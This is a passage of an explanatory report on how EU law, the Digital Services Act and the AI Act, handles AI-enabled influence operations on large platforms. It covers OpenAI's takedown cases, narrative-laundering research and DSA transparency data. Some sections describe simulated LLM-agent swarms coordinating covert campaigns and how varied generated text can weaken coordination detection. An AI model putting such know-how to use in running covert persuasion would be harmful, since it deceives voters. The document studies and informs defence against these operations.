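# Takedown or prior risk assessment: how EU law deals with AI-enabled manipulation on large platforms

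## What do takedown and prior risk assessment mean for AI-enabled manipulation?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape what a public believes or discusses while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early study of how such campaigns could use text-writing AI, refers to hundreds of operations, some foreign and some domestic, that researchers and social media companies had already documented. US intelligence agencies have publicly attributed operations around the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections to foreign governments, including Russia and Iran. Concealment separates these campaigns from ordinary politics, such as a party flooding a social network with misleading slogans under its own name.

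Online, concealment usually requires fake accounts, so platforms police a narrower category called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or about their connection to each other. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies the term in its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy to "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal" by people who rely on fake accounts. Because the definition depends on conduct, it can cover a network whose posts are all true but not a person acting alone who spreads falsehoods under a real name.

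A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. EU legislation mostly uses a wider term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the AI Act, large generative models are the typical example, and a model becomes an AI system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a model. AI agents, which take in information from their surroundings and act on it, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems, so the rules for both models and systems apply to them.

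In a hypothetical case, a company that sells gas to a European country wants voters there to reject a wind-power law in a referendum. It hires a contractor, who uses a generative model to create 400 fictitious residents, each with a name, a face, a home town and complaints about the local buses. For three months their accounts chat about football and the weather on a large social network. Two weeks before the vote, they begin to share a forged ministry memo from a website that imitates a regional newspaper. Software analyses the replies, drops the arguments that get little response and rewrites the popular ones.

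The whole scheme, including the client and the website, is an influence operation. The 400 accounts are engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They are also an AI swarm, meaning many AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that pursue a shared aim and adapt to reactions with little human direction. Most of what they post is lawful opinion that plenty of real residents hold, for instance that turbines spoil the view.

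The contractor picks a large network because the audience is there. EU law classes a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's list, updated in July 2026 with figures mostly from the companies, gives YouTube 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, TikTok 135.9 million and X 115.1 million. LinkedIn only just qualifies, with 45.2 million logged-in users. If the forged memo reached one in a thousand of TikTok's EU users, about 136,000 people would see it.

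### The two laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, contains the EU's rules for online intermediaries. These include social networks, marketplaces, app stores and travel sites, according to the European Commission's overview, *The Digital Services Act*. Small firms have lighter duties, and the heaviest fall on the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, which brought the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The three must comply by January 2027. ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine, is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The Commission enforces the special rules for very large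 platforms, and national authorities supervise the other services. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal scholar's running summary of the law, a case usually goes through requests for information, an investigation and preliminary findings before a decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid the fine by agreeing to binding changes before the decision. These rules apply only to intermediaries, so the contractor in the example has no duties under the DSA.

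The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It binds providers, who develop them and put them on the EU market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. It also applies to companies outside the EU that sell or use AI there. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the example of a developer of a CV-screening tool (the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most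 other breaches, whichever is higher; for small firms the lower figure is the limit. Article 101 sets the same 3% or €15 million ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. The Act formally applies to the contractor too, as a deployer who must disclose deepfakes, but someone running a covert campaign has a strong incentive to omit the label.

### Before and after the harm

*Ex post* takedown means removing or restricting content or accounts after they have appeared. An *ex ante* duty is an obligation to find and reduce a risk before it causes harm, often before a product or feature is released. In the wind-power case, the platform acts ex post when it finds and deletes the 400 fake residents. It acts ex ante if, well before the referendum, it works out how fake residents could exploit its sign-up process and recommendation algorithm, and changes both. The developer of the generative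 model can also act ex ante by testing before release how readily the model produces fake residents in bulk and training it to refuse.

It would be easy to file takedown under the DSA and prior assessment under the AI Act. That is wrong on both counts.

Part of the DSA deals with content after it is posted. Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must respond. When it removes or restricts something, it must send the user a statement of reasons, which also goes into the public DSA Transparency Database, and the user can appeal. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the DSA, the law leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national legislation. EU law also forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor everything their users post. These limits matter for influence operations because disinformation is not illegal as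 such, according to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, which cites the DSA's preamble. The forged memo might break a national law, but the 400 complaints about turbines almost certainly would not, so a platform that deleted them would be doing so under its own terms of service.

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires very large platforms to identify and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The DSA does not define systemic risk, but it lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects relating to gender-based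 violence, public health, the protection of minors and personal well-being. Influence operations fall under the third. Because the duty concerns risks rather than illegal posts, a platform has to consider lawful but deceptive material that its removal rules might not cover. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit.

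The AI Act also combines prior assessment with later intervention. Its classic tool for prior assessment is the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. This applies only to "high-risk" systems, and an amending law of July 2026 postponed most of the rules for them to December 2027 or later, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce systemic risks, which in the AI Act means large-scale risks specific to such models, including harmful manipulation. No regulator has to approve these models before release, but the AI Office can later ask for access to test them, require fixes, and have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions'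 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, treats the platform duties and the model duties as a single regulatory approach because they have so much in common. Under both, a company looks for large-scale risks in its own service or model, chooses countermeasures and answers to the Commission. Palumbo reads both laws as letting the company decide which of the identified risks to mitigate, and how, subject to that supervision. The main difference is that the platform duties depend on the number of users, while the model duties depend chiefly on capability, so a model developer with few customers can still be covered. The two laws overlap when a platform builds a model into its own service, as Meta did with its Imagine image generator. Compliance with the DSA's risk duties then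 creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act's, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

### Three regimes

It is more useful, then, to compare three ways of intervening than two statutes.

| Regime | Who acts | When | On what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content and accounts | Platforms of all sizes, after their own detection or a notice | After the post or account appears | Individual posts, accounts and networks of accounts | Statements of reasons in the DSA Transparency Database; platforms' transparency reports |
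| Recurring platform risk management | Very large platforms, with outside auditors and the Commission checking | At least yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on risk | The service itself: recommendation, moderation and advertising systems | Published risk assessments, audit reports and audit implementation reports |
| Duties on AI providers before release | Developers of AI systems and general-purpose models, under the AI Office or national authorities | Before release, with follow-up duties afterwards | The model or system | Developers' own tests; a short enforcement record; older product safety law as a comparison |

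The evidence is uneven, and each kind misses something. Removal data are plentiful, and the Commission is still working on them with the companies. On 2 December 2026, it discussed the database and the transparency reports with very large platforms and national regulators at its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). But removal data cover only what a platform caught, so the 400 fake residents would not appear in them if they had gone unnoticed.

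Risk reports can cover more than takedown does, since a platform can describe dangers it has not yet met. Their weakness is that the company assesses itself, and the outside auditor comes in only afterwards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the reports legalistic, lengthy and often difficult to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of the reports so that people could ask an AI assistant about them. The 2026 reports are only now coming out.

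The public record is most limited for AI providers. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied mostly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and it still describes them as its first choice of tool. These dialogues may well improve developers' practices, but they give outsiders little to check.

### Four tests

The first question about any regime is how quickly its measures take effect after a campaign starts, and whether that is soon enough to stop the campaign from achieving its aim. The decisive phase of the wind-power operation lasts two weeks, so deleting the accounts in week three comes too late to affect it. A yearly assessment cannot react within two weeks, so it works in time only if it has already led to measures that hinder the contractor before the first post.

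Each regime binds only some of the actors between the gas company and the voter: the contractor, the model's developer, the social network and the host of the fake newspaper. If the contractor had chosen a forum with ten million users, removal rules would still apply to the forum, but the yearly risk assessment would not. The contractor could also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run it outside the developer's control. The developer may have had duties before publishing the model, but it cannot cut off a copy on someone else's machine.

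Another consideration is whether a measure still works once the operator knows about it. Deleting 400 accounts achieves little if a model can create 400 replacements by the evening. A filter for particular phrases fails as soon as the software rewords its messages. Measures that raise the price of each account, or that stop unknown accounts from reaching strangers, may last longer, though an operator who started three months early has had time to get around those too.

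The last test is how much lawful speech a measure removes, hides or discourages. A retired teacher who hates the turbines may write much like one of the invented residents, and a detection system strict enough to catch all 400 of them could well catch her too. Prior measures also restrict lawful speech. If the network shows everyone less political content before a referendum, it reduces the reach of honest campaigners as well as the contractor, and a model that refuses to write political persuasion cannot help a speechwriter. Speed makes the problem worse, because if a platform deletes content within minutes, nobody has time to check whether the teacher is real.

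## How do influence operations use generative models, and what do they achieve?

The contractor in the wind-power case uses software for almost everything, from inventing the residents to rewriting their arguments. The operators whom investigators have caught so far mostly used generative models for simpler tasks, such as translation, polishing text and paperwork. A legal rule aimed at machine-run campaigns could therefore miss a team of people who use chatbots to help with their work.

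### Three levels of automation

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI-assisted content production, centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, and swarms. In AI-assisted production, people run the campaign and use a model much as they would use a translator or a copywriter. In a managed network, one operator directs the accounts of invented people, each with a name, a face and a history. In a swarm, the AI agents divide the work among themselves and change the campaign as people react.

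Swarms have the most exact definition of the three. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, set five conditions for a group of AI-controlled agents:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and a memory.
2. They pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people reply.
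4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate across platforms.

The 400 fake residents meet the first four conditions, and the fifth as well if the same software could run accounts elsewhere.

Influence operations that use generative models differ from older coordinated inauthentic behaviour mainly in their variation. Older operations relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to push a message up the rankings. Detection software generally looks for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, so it has less evidence to use when every account has its own slang, photograph and posting hours. Schroeder and colleagues also foresee a single operator running thousands of personas, agents that map a social network to find vulnerable communities, and software that tests millions of small variations on a message and spreads the most successful ones.

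Those are projections. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the *Science* paper, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They write that the components exist and are getting cheaper, and that small open-weight models on ordinary hardware can cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of a given persona. Nobody has yet tested such models in a real-world coordinated campaign. They expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credibility while models supply volume, translation and variation.

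The lack of evidence for such swarms counts for less than usual because a swarm that met all five conditions would look like a crowd of unconnected people, and researchers outside the platforms see only fragments of the data. Still, the people who warned about swarms have a strong interest in finding a real case and have not named one.

### Two false fronts

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can read what its customers type, so its reports on banned accounts show in unusual detail how operators work. On 8 October 2026 it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian campaign it named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines.

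The Russian group ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Under the name of its fictitious leader, Mia Clark, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI counted more than 60 articles from the centre. Many contained original research by staff who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians.

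Behind this respectable front, the group tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and stir up local politics. It circulated a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released another, in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

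The campaign reached furthest with a trick that needed very little technology. Posing as education officials in Lima, the operators emailed schools and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. Neither the schools, the news outlets nor the politician needed to know that Russians were involved.

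According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to discuss wage scales and whom to hire and fire. Some of their work with ChatGPT involved producing fake leaked documents and scripts for audio clips, but AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

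The operators' reports let OpenAI connect events that had looked unrelated, but their writers had every reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that the group had taken credit for events it had no part in. The group also claimed a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had earlier linked to Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. The events that outsiders confirmed, such as the school event, the articles and the official denials, are therefore stronger evidence than the operators' own tally.

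The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more in the campaign itself. They invented at least seven freelance journalists and used the model to polish long articles on the US-Iran war and prepare pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized. The earliest dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One of the invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on the progressive US site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial firm for hire, but could not say which one.

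Linvill thought AI had helped the Iranians more than the Russians, because it gave them English good enough for legitimate outlets to print. He said an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such English a few years earlier. OpenAI still concluded that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the age of AI, with some of the work made easier. Of the three levels above, Dark Clark fits AI-assisted production around a human organisation, and Bogus Bylines fits a small managed network of personas.

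### Why planted stories travelled further

OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spreads. Few have scored above two. OpenAI gave Bogus Bylines a four and Dark Clark a five, the highest rating it has given so far. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put a campaign of posts on X, which included false claims about a leak of ChatGPT user data, in Category One because it stayed on one platform and most of the posts got little or no engagement.

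The scale measures where a story travelled, not how many people believed it. Dark Clark received a five because a political figure responded in public, which is weak evidence that a campaign was influential. But the ratings fit OpenAI's finding across the cases that operators who placed false stories in established outlets reached wider audiences than those who relied on fake accounts.

Bogus Bylines allows a rough comparison within a single operation. The people who generated the articles also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles had a better chance of reaching an audience because outlets printed them, and one of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, though, and Johnson notes that the articles, too, often drew few comments.

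The explanation predates the October cases. When OpenAI first exposed covert operations in 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI raised volume and improved translation but did not solve the main problem, which was getting the content in front of people in a credible way. A model can write a thousand posts for a new account but cannot give it followers. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models*, a summary of a later OpenAI report, likewise attributes engagement mainly to reach and account size. Russia's Internet Research Agency had the same problem in 2016, even with human staff running its fake accounts. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content on Twitter, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

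A newspaper already has readers, and an editor's decision to publish reassures them. Other outlets can then pick up the story, and once it is large enough, fact-checkers and governments have to respond. Editorial review varies between outlets, though. Daily Kos told NPR that the Hoskins articles ran in its community section, where anyone can post without staff review, so the persona appeared under the site's name without persuading any editor. Fake institutes, like fake accounts, can fail if they offer nothing original. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli "expert community" whose operators used ChatGPT to write promotional comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. OpenAI reported that the institute's articles did not come from ChatGPT and that many were copies of real academic writing, sometimes under the wrong names.

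Researchers call the wider technique narrative laundering. Someone invents a story, places it on a website, gets people with large followings to repeat it, and waits until ordinary users share it as news. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, compared one such campaign with Soviet practice and found that the modern version was faster, cheaper and larger in volume, and invested little in fake personas. DFRLab's *Russia banned Armenian tomatoes. A fake Politico story blamed Europe* (2026) traces a fabricated claim that reached 18 languages within 29 hours.

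### Measuring the talk

It is harder to establish whether laundered stories change anything. Linvill, Patrick Warren and others at Clemson addressed part of the question in *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and spreads them largely through social media influencers. Linvill and Warren explained the method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

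The researchers picked 11 stories from a period of a year and a half, all accusing Zelenskyy or his wife of extravagant purchases, such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Each story had a distinctive word that made it easy to track. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier in the same post before the campaign, and nobody could discuss the story without the word "Cartier". For each story, the researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the distinctive word, before and after the story appeared. This required only post counts, which are easier to get from X than the full text, but the researchers also read a large sample of posts in full as a check.

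The stories falsely claimed that Zelenskyy had made purchases such as a yacht or a villa. Before a story's release, practically none of the posts about him mentioned it. In the week afterwards, an average of about 8% did. The study also tracked Google searches for the stories, which are better evidence that people noticed them because searching takes a little more effort than scrolling past a post.

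The design gives strong evidence of cause, since it is hard to think of another reason for Zelenskyy and Cartier to start appearing together. It is weaker on scale, because posts that mock or debunk a story contain the same word as posts that repeat it. The team also chose well-documented stories, and failed ones were probably less likely to be documented, so the 8% figure may be higher than a typical attempt achieves. The paper does not try to measure belief. Linvill argues that belief may not be the point, because a politician who watches the conversation can mistake what people are discussing for what they think.

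The study also does not examine AI. The campaign's success depended on influencers and on stories that particular communities wanted to believe, and a large number of accounts cannot replace either. In August 2026 X removed a network of about 200,000 accounts, a takedown also mentioned in the interview with Jackson and Hendrix. The network's size shows that someone can build at that scale, but not how many people saw the posts or whether the accounts adapted to anything. Adaptation matters because the *Science* definition of a swarm would exclude accounts following a fixed script, however many there were, but might include a few dozen that learned from replies.

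### Swarms in the laboratory

No one has documented a full swarm in the real world, so researchers have built small ones. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 users, each run by a large language model, a generative model that writes text. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users modelled on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. Over 50 rounds, each user saw recommended posts and decided whether to post, comment, share or follow.

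The experiment varied how much the ten campaigners knew. In one setting they knew only the goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised setting they met privately every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had done and proposed three recommendations each, and a separate agent listed the best five. Nobody told them how to coordinate. The researchers ran each setting three times.

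The more information the agents had, the more they behaved like a real covert network. They formed denser clusters, replied to each other more often and more warmly, wrote more similar messages, and shared the same posts at closer to the same time. The hashtag also caught on sooner and lasted longer. Agents that were told only their teammates' names coordinated almost as well as those that held strategy meetings, so an operator might get similar coordination just by adding a list of names to the instructions.

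Detection software looks for dense clusters, similar wording and synchronised sharing, so these agents became easier to spot as they became better organised. However, they were not instructed to hide, so the experiment did not test whether agents can coordinate this well while also varying their tone and content, as the *Science* definition requires. A fifth of the users also worked for the campaign, an unrealistically high share that would equal some 27 million accounts on TikTok in the EU.

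*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents play civilians and others play operators, while a hidden manager sends the operators guidance through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The simulation tracks each message an operator posts, which the simulated feed may show to a civilian. If a civilian sees it, a language model judges the encounter, and a fixed rule then determines whether, and by how much, the civilian's trust in a source or support for a policy changes. The researchers also ran the same simulation without the operators for comparison, and found that the simulated population's views shifted measurably when the operators were present.

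The researchers acknowledge that their simulations do not estimate persuasion in the real world. They decide before each run how exposure changes a simulated user's views, so any shift in opinion partly reflects their own assumption about how easily people are moved. Simulations also cannot show whether fake accounts would get past a real platform's sign-up checks and moderators, or whether busy people would take any notice of them. They are more useful for comparison. Because the researchers can change the feed while holding the campaign fixed, a platform could use a similar set-up to test which of two recommendation designs exposes more users to a coordinated campaign. Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to make a similar assessment before they launch a risky feature, and a relative answer would be enough to act on.

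### Features that already matter

Cheaper production is the best-documented change. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted generative AI. Across nearly 23,000 articles, the site's output doubled and the texts remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The savings are uneven, since Dark Clark still had to pay its researchers and Storm-1516 still needed influencers. Measures that raise the cost of audiences and credible identities can therefore still hinder influence operations, while measures that rely on text being expensive to write cannot.

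There is partial evidence that generative models help operators vary their text. Operators routinely use models to hide their origin. For example, the Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. This weakens any filter that depends on clumsy English. The sources do not establish whether varied text also defeats detection based on timing and shared links.

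An influence operation can persist without a swarm. The Iranian bylines lasted about 15 months, and very large platforms must assess their risks every year. An assessment can therefore catch such an operation while it is running, if the platform looks for identities that build credibility slowly as well as for sudden bursts of posts.

Operations also routinely work across platforms. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks at once, and the Burke comments were posted on five services. Each company sees only the activity on its own service. Some operators now appear to write for the crawlers that feed chatbots rather than for any platform's users. AI suppliers also see only part of an operation. Lautman describes invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, a rival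 chatbot, so a ban by one developer need not end an operation.

Autonomous coordination, real-time adaptation across thousands of accounts and slow changes to a community's norms remain forecasts. Mass persuasion is also still mostly a forecast. Laboratory experiments have found that models can shift people's beliefs in conversation, but DiResta writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns while their effect on public opinion remains in question.

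A rule aimed specifically at the predicted swarms would be hard to apply, because a platform cannot see whether two people or two hundred are behind a group of accounts. It can tell from its own records how long the accounts have existed, whether they act together and how they respond to events. A duty to look for concealed coordination therefore avoids the problem, and it also covers the hybrid campaigns already under way.

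## How does takedown work in the EU, and what do the transparency data show?

The takedown of a covert network usually starts with the platform's own searches, because only the platform can see the login times, devices and sign-up details that might connect 400 invented residents. The DSA's takedown rules largely leave those searches to the company. Article 7 lets a platform look for illegal content in good faith without losing its protection from liability for what users post. The rest of the procedure covers what happens after someone has found suspect content.

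### From a notice to a public record

Suppose a voter in the wind-power case recognises the ministry memo as a forgery. Article 16 requires hosting services of any size to give her an easy electronic way to report it as illegal content. Her notice should explain why the memo is illegal, give its exact web address and her name and email address, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. If a careful reviewer could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the memo is illegal, the law treats the platform as knowing about it. The platform must then act "expeditiously" or risk liability for the post.

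That gives platforms a strong reason to take clear-cut notices seriously, but it does little about the fake residents. Article 16 covers only notices of allegedly illegal content, and most of what the residents post is lawful. The voter can still use the ordinary "report" button to say that an account looks fake, but she is then asking the platform to apply its own rules.

Under Article 22, a national regulator can give trusted flagger status to an organisation that has expertise in spotting illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports carefully. Platforms must give a trusted flagger's notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, but they do not have to agree with them. The regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many poor notices. This priority covers only illegal content, so a trusted flagger that found the 400 residents would have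 no special right to a quick answer about them.

The DSA requires platforms to handle notices in a timely and diligent way but sets no fixed deadline for removal. The EU's separate regulation on terrorist content, by contrast, gives them one hour after an authority orders a removal. A flexible standard suits a law that covers everything from counterfeit handbags to forged memos, since a moderator may need to check a memo with the ministry before deciding. But if a platform spends ten days on a forged memo during a campaign whose decisive phase lasts two weeks, it has missed no deadline, and a regulator would have to show that ten days was too long in the circumstances.

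When the platform restricts something, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The duty covers deletion, blocking in a single country, ranking a post lower in the feed, stopping payments and suspending an account. The platform must give the facts behind the decision and the law or the clause of the terms that the user broke. It must also disclose whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative, and whether software found the content or took the decision. The duty does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly bulk spam.

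The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and Article 20 bars the platform from deciding the complaint by software alone. People whose notices the platform rejected can complain too. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets them go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to reach a decision and cannot bind either side. One dispute centre hears cases from users in Ireland and across the EU about account suspensions and removed content (McCurry, 2026, *Social media sites leaving up scam content despite reports*). Under Article 24(5), all but the smallest platforms must send each statement of reasons, with personal data removed, to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

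### Private rules do most of the work

The takedown procedure is designed for illegal content, but hardly any of the decisions in the database are based on a law. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that this estimate comes from an early study of a ten-day sample, so the exact share may have changed. Platforms rely on their terms because one set applies in all 27 member states, while the definition of illegal speech varies by country and a moderator who cites a law has to apply it correctly.

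Platforms' terms of service matter even more for influence operations, because most disinformation is lawful and a company may forbid what the law allows, as Meta does with inauthentic behaviour. Voters' protection therefore depends on how a company words its terms, which it can change, and how seriously it applies them. Article 14 of the DSA limits this freedom somewhat by requiring platforms to publish their terms in clear language and apply them with due regard for users' fundamental rights.

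### 1.58 billion statements around an election

The European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024 were the first EU-wide vote under these rules. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, academics in Italy and Germany, used the database to find out whether platforms moderated differently around the vote. They collected 1.58 billion statements of reasons covering March to October 2024 from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. The volumes differ enormously. TikTok filed 646 million statements, X 628,000 and LinkedIn 293,000. (The eight platform counts in the paper add up to only about 1.33 billion, so the headline total needs some caution, but the comparisons over time do not depend on it.)

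For each platform, the researchers counted the statements per day and measured the average delay between the posting of an item and the decision about it. A platform that stepped up its work for the election should show more decisions, shorter delays or both. They compared three periods: the months before the vote, the weeks between the vote and the Parliament's election of the Commission president on 18 July, and the months after that. On most platforms, the number of statements grew a little faster in the middle period. Delays fell on Facebook and rose on Pinterest. The changes were modest, and the researchers found no meaningful sign that platforms had adapted to the election.

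The researchers found no sign that platforms had fallen behind in June and caught up in the autumn. They plotted the date of each decision against the date of the post it concerned, and saw no mass of decisions from September onwards about posts from the election weeks. They also examined eight of the sharpest one-day spikes, and only one had a clear link to the election. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. On two of the other days, YouTube had removed fraudulent adverts and LinkedIn had removed bogus job offers.

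The researchers could identify that spike because LinkedIn had chosen a precise label, "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". TikTok's biggest spike was harder to interpret. On 10 May 2024, four weeks before the vote, TikTok suspended large numbers of accounts, but its explanations were too generic to show whether it had removed a political network or something else.

Vague reporting of this kind has hardly declined. Platforms gave the catch-all label "scope of platform service" to an average of 43% of their statements in the database's first 100 days and 41% in the last 100 days of the study. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. TikTok dated the decision before the post existed in about 12,000 statements, a tiny share of its filings but an error that a simple check would catch. X reported that people, not software, made 99% of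 its decisions, and that it made all of them on the day the content appeared. Tessa and colleagues find this implausible because most of those decisions concerned synthetic media, which is hard to spot by hand at scale.

The database's design also contributes to the vagueness. Ranucci and colleagues compared its 17 categories with the terms of 31 very large services and found that the categories overlap. Any post that breaks a specific rule, for example on fraud, also breaks the platform's terms, so a moderator can truthfully choose either the specific category or the catch-all, and the form has no instructions on which to prefer. The researchers suggest different forms for different kinds of service and more compulsory fields.

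The null result does not prove that the platforms did nothing. As Tessa and colleagues acknowledge, a platform can take preventive steps that generate no statements, such as putting official voting information at the top of a feed. Extra removals could also be hard to see among so many statements. TikTok filed about 18 million in an average week, so 20,000 extra removals of election posts in the week of the vote would have added about 0.1%. The platforms did describe special election measures in their risk reports, but there is no way to confirm from the database that they took them.

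### One row for each decision

Even complete and accurate forms would not show a campaign. Each row in the database records one decision, usually about one post or one account. For privacy reasons, the database omits the content and anything that would identify the user, so a researcher could not tell whether two rows concern the same person or two accounts run from the same phone. If the social network found and deleted the contractor's 400 residents, the database would gain 400 rows that could look just like rows about unrelated people who had lied about their age.

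The rows also don't show how many people saw a post before it was removed, which matters more for an influence operation than the number of deletions. A fake newspaper article with a million readers would count as one decision, while 1,000 spam comments that nobody read would count as 1,000. The DSA also gives researchers a way to get data directly from very large platforms, but Ranucci and colleagues cite work showing that this access has not proved reliable. Outsiders who want to know how well takedown works therefore have to find suspicious material themselves, report it or publish it, and see what the platform does.

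### Reporting posts in an Irish election

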